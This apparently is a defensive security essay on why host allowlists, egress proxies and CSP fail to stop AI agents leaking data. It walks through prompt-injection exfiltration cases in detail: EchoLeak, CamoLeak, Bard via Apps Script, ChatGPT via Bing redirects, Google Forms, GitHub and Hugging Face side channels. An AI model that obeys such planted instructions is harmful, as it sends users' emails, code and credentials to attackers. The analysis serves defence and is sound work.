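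A customer may not know which hosts need this treatment. In April 2026, Pluto Security configured a Managed Agents environment to allow only api.github.com, but the proxy also allowed six other hosts, including api.anthropic.com and sentry.io, an error-reporting service. None of the six appeared in the configuration that Anthropic's interface returned to the customer.

Anthropic's Claude Science, an app for researchers, partly addresses this problem for storage services. Some storage addresses name the bucket in the path, which a host list cannot check. According to Anthropic's *Network requirements*, the app's sandbox always blocks the common ones. Users can still allow an address that names the bucket in the host, because the list can then admit one bucket and exclude the rest. But the sandbox allows connections to GitHub by default, including pushes. Individual users cannot turn this off,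 although an organisation that manages the list for its members can.

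## Public pages, forms and customer subdomains on allowed hosts

An attacker doesn't always have to supply a credential, because many allowed hosts let people publish pages, collect answers from strangers or run small programs. An agent can use these features to pass data to an outsider with Harbour's own account or with no account. A check on the credential, like the one Anthropic added to Cowork, doesn't stop these leaks, but a more precise allowlist entry sometimes does.

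Naming an exact subdomain, path or method narrows an allowlist entry. Let R(e) be everyone that a request allowed by entry e could reach. Harbour's condition is then R(e) ⊆ T. Narrowing an entry never adds anyone to R(e), but the condition holds only if no one outside T remains in R(e).

### Publishing on a host listed for downloads

PromptArmor warns that planted text could make an agent put its user's data in a public GitHub repository or in a gist, a short text file that any account holder can publish. The agent could do this with Harbour's GitHub token, and the attacker would only have to open a web page to read the data. An attacker can also keep further instructions on GitHub for the agent to fetch, so a single allowlist entry can let the agent both receive instructions and send out data.

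In April 2026 security researcher Aonan Guan and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University published attacks that used GitHub in this way. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* lists the three targets: Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's own Copilot agent. These agents read comments and proposed code changes, both of which strangers can write. According to SecurityWeek, the researchers got Claude's reviewer to extract credentials and report them as a security finding or in the job log. They got a full API key out of the Gemini agent. The attackers needed no server of their own. Blocking GitHub would have stopped the leaks, but it would also have stopped the agents from working.

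For package registries, a narrower entry can work well. PyPI takes uploads at a separate host, upload.pypi.org, so a list that names only pypi.org and files.pythonhosted.org allows downloads and blocks publishing, even if the proxy can read only the host. But one of Docker's sample commands allows `*.pypi.org`, which includes the upload host. A plain `pypi.org` also includes it in the firewall for GitHub's Copilot agent, because every domain entry there covers its subdomains. The npm registry uses one host for both, so the proxy has to read the HTTP method to tell a download from an upload.

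On github.com, the path identifies the project. Copilot's firewall accepts a full web address as an allowlist entry and then allows only that path and anything below it. An entry for Harbour's own projects would block a push to a stranger's repository.

Anthropic applies a similar limit in Claude Code's cloud sessions, where a dedicated proxy handles GitHub traffic. The proxy serves API requests only for repositories the user has attached to the session, and it rejects all requests to GitHub's GraphQL API, whatever credential they carry. Anthropic doesn't explain why it blocks GraphQL, but those requests all go to one path and name the repository in the body, so a path rule couldn't separate them by repository. The default allowlist for these sessions also includes gitlab.com and bitbucket.org, and Anthropic describes no comparable limit for either.

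A path rule also fails if Harbour's own project is public, because the agent can post a secret in a comment on a permitted page, where anyone can read it.

### Read requests that send data

OpenAI's Codex can be limited to read requests such as GET, which blocks ordinary uploads. But a GET request can still carry data, and some services store that data.

Companies put docs.google.com on their allowlists because they keep documents there, but the same host serves Google Forms, which anyone can create. PromptArmor's guide to allowlists warns about form links with the answers already filled in, but its example link only opens the form and submits nothing by itself. The leak in PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* used a different address, which submits the answers as soon as something fetches it.

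Superhuman is an email program with an AI assistant. In PromptArmor's demonstration, a user asks the assistant to summarise recent mail, and one unopened message contains planted instructions. The assistant ends its reply with an image whose address is a link that submits the attacker's form, with the text of other emails filled in. The user's browser submits the form when it tries to load the image. Superhuman's CSP blocked images from unknown hosts but allowed docs.google.com, which hosted the form. One response leaked the full text of several emails, and another leaked parts of more than 40.

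PromptArmor reported the flaw on a Friday in December 2025, and Superhuman disabled the affected features the following Monday. In April 2026, PromptArmor reported the same exfiltration route in OpenAI's Codex, which by then could also sort a user's mail. According to PromptArmor's *Codex Exfiltrates Connector Data*, OpenAI has fixed it.

A method rule would not have helped in either product, because browsers load images with GET. Superhuman's allowlist entry already named an exact host, so a narrower host rule would not have helped there either. A path rule could have worked, because each form has its own identifier in the path, and a rule allowing only the paths of Harbour's documents would block the attacker's form.

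Some hosts are designed to record requests from anyone. Willison's *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”* discusses Antigravity, Google's AI coding tool, whose browser could by default visit only domains on an allowlist. The allowlist included webhook.site, where anyone can create a URL and see the requests sent to it. PromptArmor showed that a poisoned web page could make the agent open such a URL with the user's AWS credentials in the query string. Few users of a coding tool need webhook.site, so removing the entry would be simpler than narrowing it.

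An agent can leak a secret through an allowed host without including it in a request. According to MITRE's *Claude Code* (2026), an entry in the public register of software flaws, Anthropic had pre-approved huggingface.co for Claude Code's page-fetching tool. Hugging Face is a site where people share AI models, and it counts how often visitors download certain files. An attacker could have the agent fetch files from the attacker's own repositories, then read the data from the download counts.

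For example, suppose there are eight such repositories and the agent downloads a file from some of them. Each repository's download count either rises or stays the same, which gives 2⁸ = 256 possible patterns, enough to encode one character of a password. Every request looks like an ordinary download, so a filter that searches addresses for secrets would find nothing.

The register rates the flaw medium severity and lists no known exploitation. Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.163. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54316* attributes the flaw to a lack of path restrictions. A rule that allowed only repositories the user had chosen would have blocked this route.

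### The Google Bard leak

Bard, as Google's chatbot was then called, had a leak of this kind in 2023, just after Google gave it extensions that let it read a user's Drive, Docs and Gmail. In November, Willison (2023) described the leak as the first reported prompt injection attack on the extensions.

Rehberger, who later found the upload route in Claude, explains the attack in Embrace The Red's *Hacking Google Bard*. It began with instructions planted in a Google Doc, which an attacker can share with someone who never asked for it. Bard may then find the Doc while searching that person's files. Bard could also include images in its answers, so Rehberger first thought of using an image on an outside server, with part of the conversation written into the image's URL.

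Google's CSP blocked that image but allowed images from `*.google.com` and `*.googleusercontent.com`, so Rehberger looked for a Google service that would run an outsider's code. Apps Script lets any Google user write a small program and call it through an address on script.google.com. Rehberger's program copied whatever it received in the query into a Google Doc that Rehberger owned. A setting let anyone call the program without logging in.

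The planted text instructed Bard to put the first 20 words of the conversation in the query of an image address that pointed to this program. Bard had trouble inserting the words in the right place until Rehberger added examples, and he needed ten tries to get the text right. After that, opening the malicious Doc in Bard made the browser request the supposed image from an allowed host. The program then ran, and the words appeared in Rehberger's Doc.

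Google ran the chatbot, wrote the CSP, operated the allowed host and stored the document that received the words, so trusting Google did not protect the user.

Rehberger reported the problem on 19 September 2023, and Google confirmed a fix a month later. The CSP had not changed and Bard still displayed images, so Rehberger guessed that Google had added a filter to keep Bard from writing data into image addresses.

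A list of the exact hosts that serve Google's own images would have left out script.google.com, so a browser that checked only the host would have stopped this version of the attack. Google seems to have kept trusting its own domains, though. In 2024 Embrace The Red reported that Colab, Google's service for running code in a browser, showed a confirmation page before following links to outside sites but not before following links to Google domains, including those to Apps Script programs.

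### Wildcards that admit every customer

Cloud providers often give each customer's resources their own subdomain, so a wildcard entry for the provider's domain allows every customer's subdomain. The default list for Claude Code's cloud sessions includes `*.amazonaws.com`, `*.googleapis.com` and `*.r2.cloudflarestorage.com`, which Cloudflare uses for file storage.

Suppose Harbour stores the output of its software builds in an Amazon S3 bucket called harbour-builds, and that it trusts Amazon as well as its other suppliers. It could let its agent reach the bucket with any of these entries:

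| Entry e | What it admits | R(e) | Within T? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `*.amazonaws.com` | Resources of every AWS customer | Amazon and anyone who opens an AWS account | No |
| `s3.amazonaws.com` | A shared address, with the bucket named in the path | Amazon and anyone who has a bucket | No |
| `harbour-builds.s3.amazonaws.com` | Harbour's bucket | Amazon, Harbour and anyone Harbour lets into the bucket | Yes, if Harbour keeps the bucket private |

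The wildcard covers any bucket an attacker creates, even after Harbour has written its list. Listing the exact bucket name avoids this, and a proxy can enforce it by reading only the host. PromptArmor recommends exact names, but an agent's vendor can't put them in a default list because it doesn't know its customers' bucket names.

A wildcard can let in whole servers as well as storage. PromptArmor notes that an attacker can rent a virtual machine on Microsoft's Azure cloud and choose a name for it under cloudapp.azure.com. An entry for `*.azure.com` then allows the agent to contact a server that the attacker controls, much as it could without an allowlist.

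An entry can work as a wildcard without an asterisk. Codex's "Common dependencies" preset includes azure.com and google.com, and the preset for Kiro, a coding agent from AWS, includes both of those and amazonaws.com. These entries probably cover subdomains, because both lists also contain githubusercontent.com, which would be of little use otherwise. GitHub serves files from its subdomains, such as raw.githubusercontent.com. If so, each preset lets the agent reach any Azure customer's virtual machine.

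### What the proxy has to read

A browser or an agent's page-fetching tool has the full address before it encrypts a request, so it can apply a path rule without decrypting anything. CSP entries, for example, can include paths, although redirects weaken these restrictions. An egress proxy has to decrypt the traffic before it can apply a path rule. To decrypt traffic, the gateway described in Cloudflare's *HTTP filtering* needs Cloudflare's certificate installed on each device.

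GitHub's *SSL Bump* describes a firewall for agents that, by default, can allow github.com but can't restrict the agent to one organisation's projects there. With the SSL Bump option on, the firewall creates a certificate authority for the session and makes the agent's container trust it. It can then decrypt and re-encrypt traffic, much as Cowork's proxy does, and compare each full address with the permitted patterns.

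This option breaks programs that accept only one particular certificate, and it doesn't support HTTP/3, the newest version of the web's transfer protocol. Anyone who steals the session's private key could impersonate any https site for up to a day, though the danger seems limited because only the agent's container trusts the certificate. An attacker who took over the proxy would be a bigger problem, since every credential the agent uses passes through it in readable form. GitHub advises against the option for "Running untrusted code or AI agents", which is odd because the firewall is made for agents and one of GitHub's own examples runs Copilot with the option on.

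Decrypting requests can also make exact-host entries more reliable. In domain fronting, a program gives the proxy one hostname and puts another inside the encrypted request. Docker lists this among its cautions about network policies. If the receiving servers use the inner name, a proxy that doesn't decrypt the request can't detect the mismatch.

A proxy that can read requests can check several conditions at once. Coder's *Rules engine documentation*, which covers another agent firewall, describes rules that combine a method, a domain and a path. With these, Harbour could permit GET requests to the npm store and allow uploads only to its own projects on GitHub. Each rule has to specify all three parts, because an omitted part matches everything. For example, a rule that gives only npm's domain would permit publishing. The rules don't cover the body of a request, so they couldn't control who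 receives mail that an agent sends through an online service.

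## Allowed hosts that pass requests on

Even a rule that specifies a method, a host and a path applies only to the first address a request goes to. Some servers then pass the request, or the data in it, to a machine that isn't on the list. In a redirect, the listed server replies with a different address, and the client (the browser or program that made the request) contacts that address. In a server-side fetch, the listed server contacts the other address for the client.

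| | Redirect | Server-side fetch |
|---|---|---|
| Who contacts the unlisted host | The agent's program or the user's browser | The listed service |
| Result if the check covers only the first address | Data gets out | Data gets out |
| Result if the check covers every address the client contacts | The check blocks the unlisted host | Data gets out |

### Redirects past a check on the first address

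Web servers commonly send redirects when a page has moved, when a visitor has to log in first, or when a site counts clicks on its links. Browsers and many download tools follow them automatically.

A redirect leaks private data only if the second request contains that data. The simplest way to arrange this is through an open redirect, a page that forwards visitors to whatever address they put in its query. Suppose Harbour lists help.example.net, which has such a page. Planted text could make the agent request that page with a query containing an address on the attacker's server that includes a customer's name. The page sends the address back as a redirect, the agent's program fetches it, and the name appears in the attacker's server log.

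OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (January 2026) gives redirects as one reason a list of trusted sites, though helpful, isn't enough. Many legitimate sites support redirects, so checking only the first domain can approve a link that redirects to an attacker's site. OpenAI now checks whether the exact URL was already public.

ChatGPT had this weakness. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* (2025), an advisory from a security firm, describes a check called url_safe that ChatGPT ran on links and images before displaying them. The check always approved bing.com, but Bing's search results use tracking links on bing.com that redirect to the listed sites. Every site in Bing's index therefore has a bing.com address that redirects to it, which Tenable called "essentially an open redirect as a service".

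The comparison isn't exact, because an attacker can't alter a tracking link and so can't write stolen text into it. In Tenable's *HackedGPT* (2025), the researchers got around this by having Bing index one page for each letter of the alphabet, then making ChatGPT display the links in the order that spelled out the data. To leak "Hello", ChatGPT would display five links.

The choice and order of the requests carry the secret, which does not appear in any of those links. With k fixed addresses, a sequence of n requests can express kⁿ different messages. With one address for each of 26 letters, five requests can spell any of 26⁵ = 11,881,376 strings. Rehberger described the method in 2023, and Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* describes two obstacles to it. Requests may arrive out of order, and browsers cache what they have already loaded,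 so the second L in "Hello" might never reach the attacker.

In one of Tenable's demonstrations, a user asked ChatGPT to summarise a blog post with instructions planted in a comment. ChatGPT used a separate model, SearchGPT, to read web pages, and that model had no access to the user's saved memories. But SearchGPT could include further instructions in its answer, and ChatGPT followed them when the user sent another message. ChatGPT then displayed images through the Bing links, which sent private information to the attacker's server.

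Tenable reported the url_safe bypass in December 2024 and had asked for an update six times by early March 2025. OpenAI had not fixed it when the advisory came out. In November 2025, Tenable wrote that it had worked with OpenAI to fix some of its findings, and that several still worked in the newer GPT-5 version of ChatGPT.

### Checking every address

An egress proxy largely avoids this problem. After a redirect, the agent's program has to request a tunnel to the new host from the proxy, which checks the new name against the list as it did the first. Redirects mainly defeat checks that run before any request goes out, as url_safe did. They also defeat a page-fetching tool that checks the address it receives and then lets an ordinary download library follow the redirects.

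Such a tool can also check each redirect. AI SDK's *Secure URL fetching*, part of the documentation for a toolkit for building AI applications, describes doing this to stop an outside address from redirecting into the developer's internal network. A tool can enforce an allowlist the same way, by stopping at each redirect, checking the new address against the list, and continuing only if the address passes.

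An allowlist still permits a redirect from one listed host to another. If the rules name only hosts, the attacker gains nothing, because the agent could have contacted the second host directly. But a redirect can reach a forbidden path if the rules also restrict paths and the check after a redirect ignores them, as it does in browsers enforcing Content Security Policy.

### Why Content Security Policy ignores paths after a redirect

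A website can use CSP to allow images from only one directory on a host. After a redirect, though, the browser checks only that the new host is on the list and ignores the path.

Browsers do this to protect the privacy of people who visit a malicious website. Suppose social.example/my-photo redirects each logged-in member of a social network to their own picture, such as social.example/photos/anna. An attacker's page could include the first address as an image and send a CSP that allows only those two paths. If browsers checked the path after a redirect, the image would load only for Anna, and the page could detect whether it had loaded. The attacker could identify other visitors by trying other names.

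In February 2014, members of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes the CSP standard, discussed how to stop this leak. West (2014), of Google, first proposed dropping paths from CSP, but changed course after several teams said paths were important to them. Checking only the first URL would have ended the leak, but Sigbjørn Vik, of the browser maker Opera, pointed out in a summary West later quoted that any open redirect on an allowed host would then make the policy useless. Another proposal was to hide from the page whether a resource had loaded, but West thought this couldn't be done because a page has too many indirect ways to find out.

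West preferred a compromise suggested by another participant, Egor Homakov. In the version West proposed in May, browsers ignore the path of an address reached through a redirect but still check the host. A page can still detect a redirect from one host to another. West explained that the working group had no good solution for that and accepted the risk.

Vik had objected to the February version of the compromise, arguing that a website's author who added a path to tighten a policy might accidentally weaken it because of an unrelated open redirect. The May version seems to avoid this by keeping the host check, but it still lets a redirect undo the path restriction.

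A path rule could have blocked Superhuman's leak through Google Forms, for example. But if any host on the email program's list had an open redirect at a permitted address, planted text could have sent the browser there first, with the form's address as the destination. After the redirect, the browser would have checked only that the form's host, docs.google.com, was on the list before submitting the form. An open redirect on one listed host can therefore bypass the path restrictions on every other host in the policy.

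Weichselbaum and colleagues note that complex web applications often have redirectors, such as for logins, and conclude that path restrictions in CSP can't be relied on for security. In a 2019 message, Oda, of Intel, quotes West as calling path restrictions "more or less neutered". W3C's *Content Security Policy Level 3*, an August 2026 working draft, still allows them.

An egress proxy that decrypts traffic doesn't need this exception. Harbour writes the proxy's rules itself, and a program that receives a redirect can already read the destination, so checking the path reveals nothing new. The proxy can apply the full rule to every request, including those that follow a redirect.

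### When the listed server makes the second request

Suppose the storage service Harbour uses lets customers save a picture by giving its web address. The agent sends that address to api.example.com, and the storage company's server fetches the picture. If text planted by an attacker tells the agent to use an address on the attacker's server and add a client's bank details to it, the storage company's server sends those details to the attacker when it requests the address. Harbour's egress proxy can't check that request because it starts on the storage company's network. The proxy handles only the agent's connection to api.example.com.

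If host h fetches any address a caller supplies, then R(h) includes everyone who can run a web server, even if outsiders can't get an account on h. Harbour's own file server, files.harbour.example, met the condition R(h) ⊆ T because only staff could use it, but it would no longer do so if somebody turned on previews for any link. Requiring Harbour's own credential doesn't prevent this, which is why Anthropic's repaired proxy for Cowork also blocks the headers that enable server-side fetch. To be confined in Lampson's sense, the storage service would have to apply Harbour's allowlist to its own outgoing requests.

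Link previews, also known as unfurling, are a common form of server-side fetch. When someone posts a link in Slack or Telegram, the company's servers fetch the page so the app can show its title and a picture. Willison (2024) describes how this could leak data from a chatbot that has access to private information. Planted text makes the chatbot post a link with the data in its address, and the messaging company's servers send that data to the attacker's server when they fetch the preview. According to PromptArmor, the same can happen to people who use agents such as OpenClaw through a messaging app, and OpenClaw is exposed by default on Telegram. Without previews, the user would usually have to click the link for the data to leak.

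A host allowlist can't block this leak without cutting off the conversation, because the agent has to reach the messaging service to answer its user. Rehberger pointed out that Slack lets the program that posts a message turn off previews for that message. Turning them off should work well if the setting is in ordinary code that the agent can't change.

Language model providers may also fetch files from their own servers. A developer can often give the model the URL of an image or document instead of the file. The AI SDK documentation warns that the provider then downloads the file, so the SDK's checks on redirects don't apply.

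### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their organisation's email, files and chats. In January 2025, the security firm Aim Security found that an outsider could steal this material by sending an employee one email. The attack worked when the employee asked Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email, even if the employee never opened it or clicked anything.

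*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) explains how the attack got past several defences. The attacker wrote the email as if to its human recipient and never mentioned AI, so Microsoft's filter for planted instructions missed it. The email repeated the instructions under headings on many workplace topics, which made Copilot more likely to retrieve it. The instructions told Copilot to find the most sensitive information available and put it in the address of an image. Copilot normally removed outside links from its answers, but it missed links written in a less common way.

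The browser's CSP was the remaining obstacle. Its list of permitted image sources had 29 different entries, almost all for Microsoft's own services, and eleven of them were wildcards. A redirect from a listed host would not have worked, because the CSP would have blocked the attacker's host when the browser followed the redirect. Ravia gives a different reason, that a browser expecting an image doesn't follow redirects, but browsers do follow them for images. The researchers therefore needed a listed service that would itself fetch the attacker's address.

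They found one in SharePoint, which organisations use for internal websites. The entry `*.sharepoint.com` covers every customer's site, including one that an attacker sets up. SharePoint also has a feature for embedding outside content, which makes Microsoft's servers send requests to outside addresses. The attack worked only if the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site.

The researchers then found a service belonging to Teams, Microsoft's chat and meetings product, that needed no invitation. The allowlist entry `*.teams.microsoft.com` covered it. SC Media quotes a Microsoft employee as saying that Teams uses this service to retrieve and cache outside images for link previews. When the browser tried to load the image in Copilot's answer, it contacted Teams. Teams then contacted the attacker's server, using the address that contained the stolen data.

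Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, also identify Teams as the relay. They classify this step as a server-side fetch, which would come from Microsoft's servers, but at one point they write that the request in the attacker's log could instead come from the victim's network address.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before the researchers made it public on 11 June, and said no customers had been affected. Ravia believes no setting available to administrators could have prevented the leak. Microsoft might have prevented it by allowing only the exact hosts that Copilot's images came from, if Copilot didn't need the Teams preview service.

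### CamoLeak in GitHub Copilot Chat

When a project's description on GitHub includes an image from another website, GitHub replaces the image's address with one on camo.githubusercontent.com. A GitHub service called Camo then fetches the image and passes it to the reader's browser. This lets GitHub's content security policy (CSP) block images from hosts that GitHub doesn't own.

GitHub adds a cryptographic signature to each address it converts, and Camo rejects any address without a valid one, a protection the Teams service apparently lacked. Copilot Chat, GitHub's built-in assistant, can't produce a signature while it writes an answer, so planted text can't make it put stolen data into a working Camo address.

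Legit Security's *CamoLeak* describes how a researcher got data out anyway in June 2025. The researcher had GitHub convert a set of image addresses, one for each letter and symbol, into signed Camo addresses, then put these addresses and instructions for Copilot in a hidden comment on a proposed code change. When another user asked Copilot about the change, Copilot could read that user's private projects and spell out their contents in images. Camo fetched the images from the researcher's server, and the order of the requests revealed the text.

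The images were single transparent pixels, so the victim saw nothing unusual. Copilot also added a random number to each address so that a repeated letter would trigger a new request instead of loading a stored copy. In one demonstration, the researcher obtained the description of an undisclosed security flaw from a private project. In another, Copilot searched the victim's code for AWS keys and leaked the result.

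Tenable used the same method with Bing's tracking links, but with a redirect instead of a server-side fetch. Camo's signature shows that GitHub created the address, but GitHub will create one for anybody who submits an image. The signature doesn't show that the person viewing the answer wanted the image, or that the sequence of images carries no message.

GitHub told Legit Security that it had fixed the flaw by 14 August 2025. Copilot Chat no longer displayed any images. The OECD's *GitHub Copilot Chat Vulnerability Exposes Private Code and Secrets* (2025), an entry in an AI incident monitor, lists reports from 8 October onwards. It classifies the case as actual harm, although Legit Security describes only its own demonstrations.

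EchoLeak and CamoLeak both got past a browser's CSP, but an egress proxy that checks only hosts would have allowed the same requests. The "Common dependencies" preset in OpenAI's Codex includes microsoft.com and githubusercontent.com. Those entries probably cover subdomains, in which case the preset allows both the Teams preview service and Camo. Microsoft may have restricted the Teams service when it fixed EchoLeak. GitHub fixed CamoLeak by removing images from Copilot Chat, which wouldn't stop a different agent from requesting a planted set of Camo addresses in order.

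## What large studies of browser allowlists measured

EchoLeak and CamoLeak show that one listed host can be enough to defeat an allowlist, but they don't show how many allowlists contain such a host. Researchers can measure this for CSP because a website sends its allowlist to anyone who requests a page. Most of the studies are about scripts, which CSP was mainly designed to control.

In cross-site scripting, an attacker gets code into somebody else's web page. For example, a shop might display customers' reviews without removing code that one customer has written into a review. Other visitors' browsers then run that code as if the shop had written it, so it can read what they see and act in their name. CSP is a second line of defence for websites with such a flaw. It makes the browser refuse to load scripts from hosts outside the list. The browser also refuses inline scripts, which are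 written directly into the page, unless the policy allows them.

### How the 2016 study worked

Weichselbaum and colleagues at Google took their policies from one of the company's search indexes, which covered about 106 billion web addresses on a billion hostnames, all crawled in the previous 20 days or so. About 3.9 billion of the addresses came with a CSP, but large sites dominate a count of addresses. Counting by hostname gave about 1.7 million, but a million of those belonged to five e-commerce applications that used only a few policies between them. The researchers therefore removed values that change from visit to visit, put the rules in a standard order and counted each distinct policy once, which left 26,011 policies.

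A program then checked each policy for four weaknesses:

1. It allows inline scripts without a nonce, a single-use value that marks an approved script.
2. It restricts scripts but not plugins such as Flash, which could also run an attacker's code.
3. It allows scripts from any host.
4. It lists a host with content that an attacker could use to run code.

A policy counted as bypassable if it had any of these. An attacker would still need a cross-site scripting flaw to break into the site, but the policy would then do nothing to contain the attack.

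The first three weaknesses are visible in the policy, but the fourth depends on what the listed hosts contain. The researchers therefore searched the index for JSONP endpoints and copies of AngularJS, either of which makes a host unsafe.

### JSONP endpoints and copies of AngularJS

JSONP is an old technique for sharing data between websites despite the same-origin policy. A page can load scripts from other sites, so a JSONP service delivers its data as a script. For example, a page that requests a weather forecast includes the name of one of its own functions, such as showWeather, in the request. The weather service replies with a script that calls showWeather with the forecast.

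Many of these services copy whatever name they receive into the reply. An attacker can send code in place of the name, and the service sends back a script containing that code. If the weather service is on the page's list, the browser runs the script.

The researchers looked for such services by picking out addresses with a query parameter named callback, cb, json or jsonp. They changed the parameter's value, requested the address again and checked whether the new value appeared at the start of the reply. They found JSONP endpoints on 194,908 domains. About 39% of the bypasses let an attacker run any code. The researchers considered the others equally harmful in practice, although those only let an attacker call functions that the page already had.

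AngularJS, a library for building interactive pages, evaluates expressions it finds in a page's text. An attacker who can insert text into a page can insert an expression, along with a tag that loads AngularJS from a listed host. The browser allows the library because its host is listed, and it ignores the expression because that isn't a script. AngularJS then evaluates the expression. The attack works even if the site doesn't use AngularJS, as long as a listed host has a copy. The researchers searched for a distinctive piece of the library's source code and found it on 101,330 domains.

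A JSONP endpoint or a copy of AngularJS endangers only other websites that allowlist the host offering it. The host's operator therefore typically has no reason to remove it, and may never learn that another website has allowlisted the host.

### Separating unsafe hosts from other mistakes

The study's best-known result is that 94.72% of the policies could be bypassed. Most of that figure comes from weaknesses other than unsafe hosts, as the breakdown shows. Many policies had more than one weakness, so some are counted in more than one column.

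| Group of policies | Number | Allow inline scripts | Leave plugins open | Allow any host | List an unsafe host | Bypassable in at least one way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All distinct policies | 26,011 | 84.38% | 12.04% | 22.12% | 75.81% | 94.72% |
| Enforced policies meant to control scripts | 22,425 | 87.63% | 9.4% | 21.48% | 79.17% | 94.68% |
| Strict policies | 2,437 | 0% | 14.28% | 0% | 41.65% | 51.05% |

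Of the 24,637 bypassable policies, 21,947 allowed inline scripts. An attacker could write code directly into the page, so these policies would have failed even if every host on their lists had been safe.

A second study from the same year reached a similar figure by judging policies on their wording alone, without examining any hosts. In *Content Security Problems?*, Calzavara, Rabitti and Bugliesi collected policies from the home pages of the million most popular websites in March 2016 and found 3,220 sites that enforced one. A policy failed if it allowed inline scripts without a nonce or a similar limit, allowed scripts from anywhere, or had no rule about scripts. By that test, 2,974 of the sites (92.4%) had no robust protection against an attacker's code. More than a thousand of them had no rule about scripts, and many sites used CSP only to control which other sites could display their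 pages in a frame.

The 75.81% figure is more relevant to host lists because it counts policies that listed at least one unsafe host. But most of those policies also allowed inline scripts, so their host lists could stop little, and the people who wrote them may not have chosen the hosts carefully.

The strict policies are a fairer test of allowlists because they avoid the obvious mistakes of allowing inline scripts or scripts from any host, so their protection depends on which hosts they list. They did better than average, but 1,015 of the 2,437 (41.65%) still listed an unsafe host that made the policy bypassable. Another 229 were bypassable only because they didn't restrict plugins, a danger that has largely gone since browsers dropped Flash.

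### The hosts that most sites listed

The researchers also examined the 15 entries that appeared most often in script rules. Thirteen of them belonged to Google or to Yandex, the Russian search company. Listing any one of 12 entries made a policy bypassable. Listing either of two others, both for Google Analytics, did so only if the policy also let pages turn text into code, which about 82% of policies with script rules did. The researchers' tools found no bypass for the remaining entry, connect.facebook.net.

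These companies are reputable, and some of the unsafe content was there on purpose. Google runs ajax.googleapis.com to supply websites with popular code libraries, which included AngularJS. A developer who allowlisted that host to load a different library also allowed AngularJS.

The ten hosts responsible for the most bypasses were enough to defeat 68% of all the policies. Repairing them would have helped little, because most lists with one unsafe host evidently had others. If the operators of those ten hosts had removed every JSONP endpoint and copy of AngularJS, the remaining unsafe hosts would still have defeated 66% of the policies.

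### How far the figures are lower bounds

Weichselbaum and colleagues describe their counts of unsafe lists as a lower bound, mainly because many bypasses depend on the particular application and are hard to find with a program. Their program looked for two kinds of unsafe content, and they knew of others. A browser may accept almost any reply as a script if it is valid JavaScript. Spreadsheet exports, error messages that repeat part of the request, and user-uploaded files can all meet this condition, but the researchers didn't search for them.

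*Dont Trust The DOM* (Lekies, 2017) looked for "script gadgets", pieces of legitimate code that turn harmless-looking page text into running code, as AngularJS does. All but one of the popular web frameworks tested had them, so a search for AngularJS alone misses many libraries an attacker could use. The 2016 checks also ignored hosts that no longer belonged to anyone. *Complex Security Policy?* (Roth, Barron and colleagues) found that over 13% of sites trying to control scripts had listed domains that had expired, were obviously misspelled or pointed to private network addresses.

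Part of the 2016 count may have been too high, because the researchers flagged a policy if any version of AngularJS was on a listed host, and not every copy gives an attacker a working route. Roth, Backes and Stock (2020), in *Assessing the Impact of Script Gadgets on CSP at Scale*, simulated a cross-site scripting flaw in each of 248 websites with sensible script rules and tried to load a vulnerable version of the library from a listed host. They counted a site only if the attack ran. Of the 29 sites that listed a host with AngularJS, 24 were open to the attack, just under 10% of the 248. The equivalent figure for strict policies in 2016 was 24%, although the two studies drew on different sets of sites.

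The correction hardly changes the overall result. Of the 1,015 strict policies with an unsafe host, 968 listed one with a JSONP endpoint, and the researchers had tested how those endpoints reply. Even if every AngularJS finding were wrong, at least 39.7% of strict policies would still list an unsafe host, compared with the published 41.65%.

The 2020 study also considered what would happen if websites without a CSP adopted one. For each of the 10,000 most popular sites, the researchers generated a sensible policy from the scripts that the site already used. More than a third of the sites would still have been open to an attack through AngularJS, because hosts that they relied on for vital functions also had unsafe libraries on them.

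### More recent scans

CSP has spread a good deal since 2016, and three organisations have published recent counts. HTTP Archive regularly loads millions of web pages and records how they are built. *Security*, a chapter of its 2025 Web Almanac, puts CSP adoption at 21.9%, up from 18.5% a year before. Report URI's *10 years of watching the web* describes a 13 June 2026 scan of the million most popular sites, of which 819,002 responded. CentralCSP's *State of the Web 2026*, published in August 2026, covers 521,442 domains.

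| | HTTP Archive, 2025 | Report URI, June 2026 | CentralCSP, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites with a CSP | 21.9% | 20.8% | 22.0% |
| Allow inline scripts | 92% of script rules | 46.8% of policies | 37.1% of sites with a CSP |
| List a host with a known JSONP endpoint | No figure | No figure | 22.5% of sites with a CSP |
| List a host with a known script gadget | No figure | No figure | 20.9% of sites with a CSP |

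The three studies report nearly the same adoption rates. Their figures for inline scripts differ mostly because they are percentages of different totals. Only 39.4% of the sites with a CSP in CentralCSP's scan have a specific rule for scripts, and HTTP Archive's 92% apparently refers only to policies with such a rule. Sites without one use CSP for simpler jobs, such as making browsers switch to encrypted connections. HTTP Archive found that three quarters of the policies were at most 86 characters long, which leaves room for very few hosts.

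The same difference makes it hard to compare CentralCSP's 22.5% with the 75.81% from 2016. The older study counted each distinct policy once, whereas CentralCSP counts sites, including those whose policies have no rule for scripts. Among sites with a specific script rule, the share that list a JSONP host could be as high as 57%, but it is probably lower because some of the flagged sites may rely on CSP's general rule instead. That share also depends on which endpoints CentralCSP catalogued. The scan shows that unsafe hosts are still common on allowlists, but not whether the lists have become safer.

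Nine of the ten most common hosts in HTTP Archive's count belong to Google, including Google Analytics, and the tenth is connect.facebook.net.

### Who runs the CentralCSP scan and how it scores

CentralCSP sells a service that collects reports of CSP violations from visitors' browsers, so it benefits when websites conclude that their policies need work. Report URI sells a similar service. This commercial interest is a reason to look at how the scores work, but it doesn't make the counts wrong, and CentralCSP's adoption figure matches HTTP Archive's.

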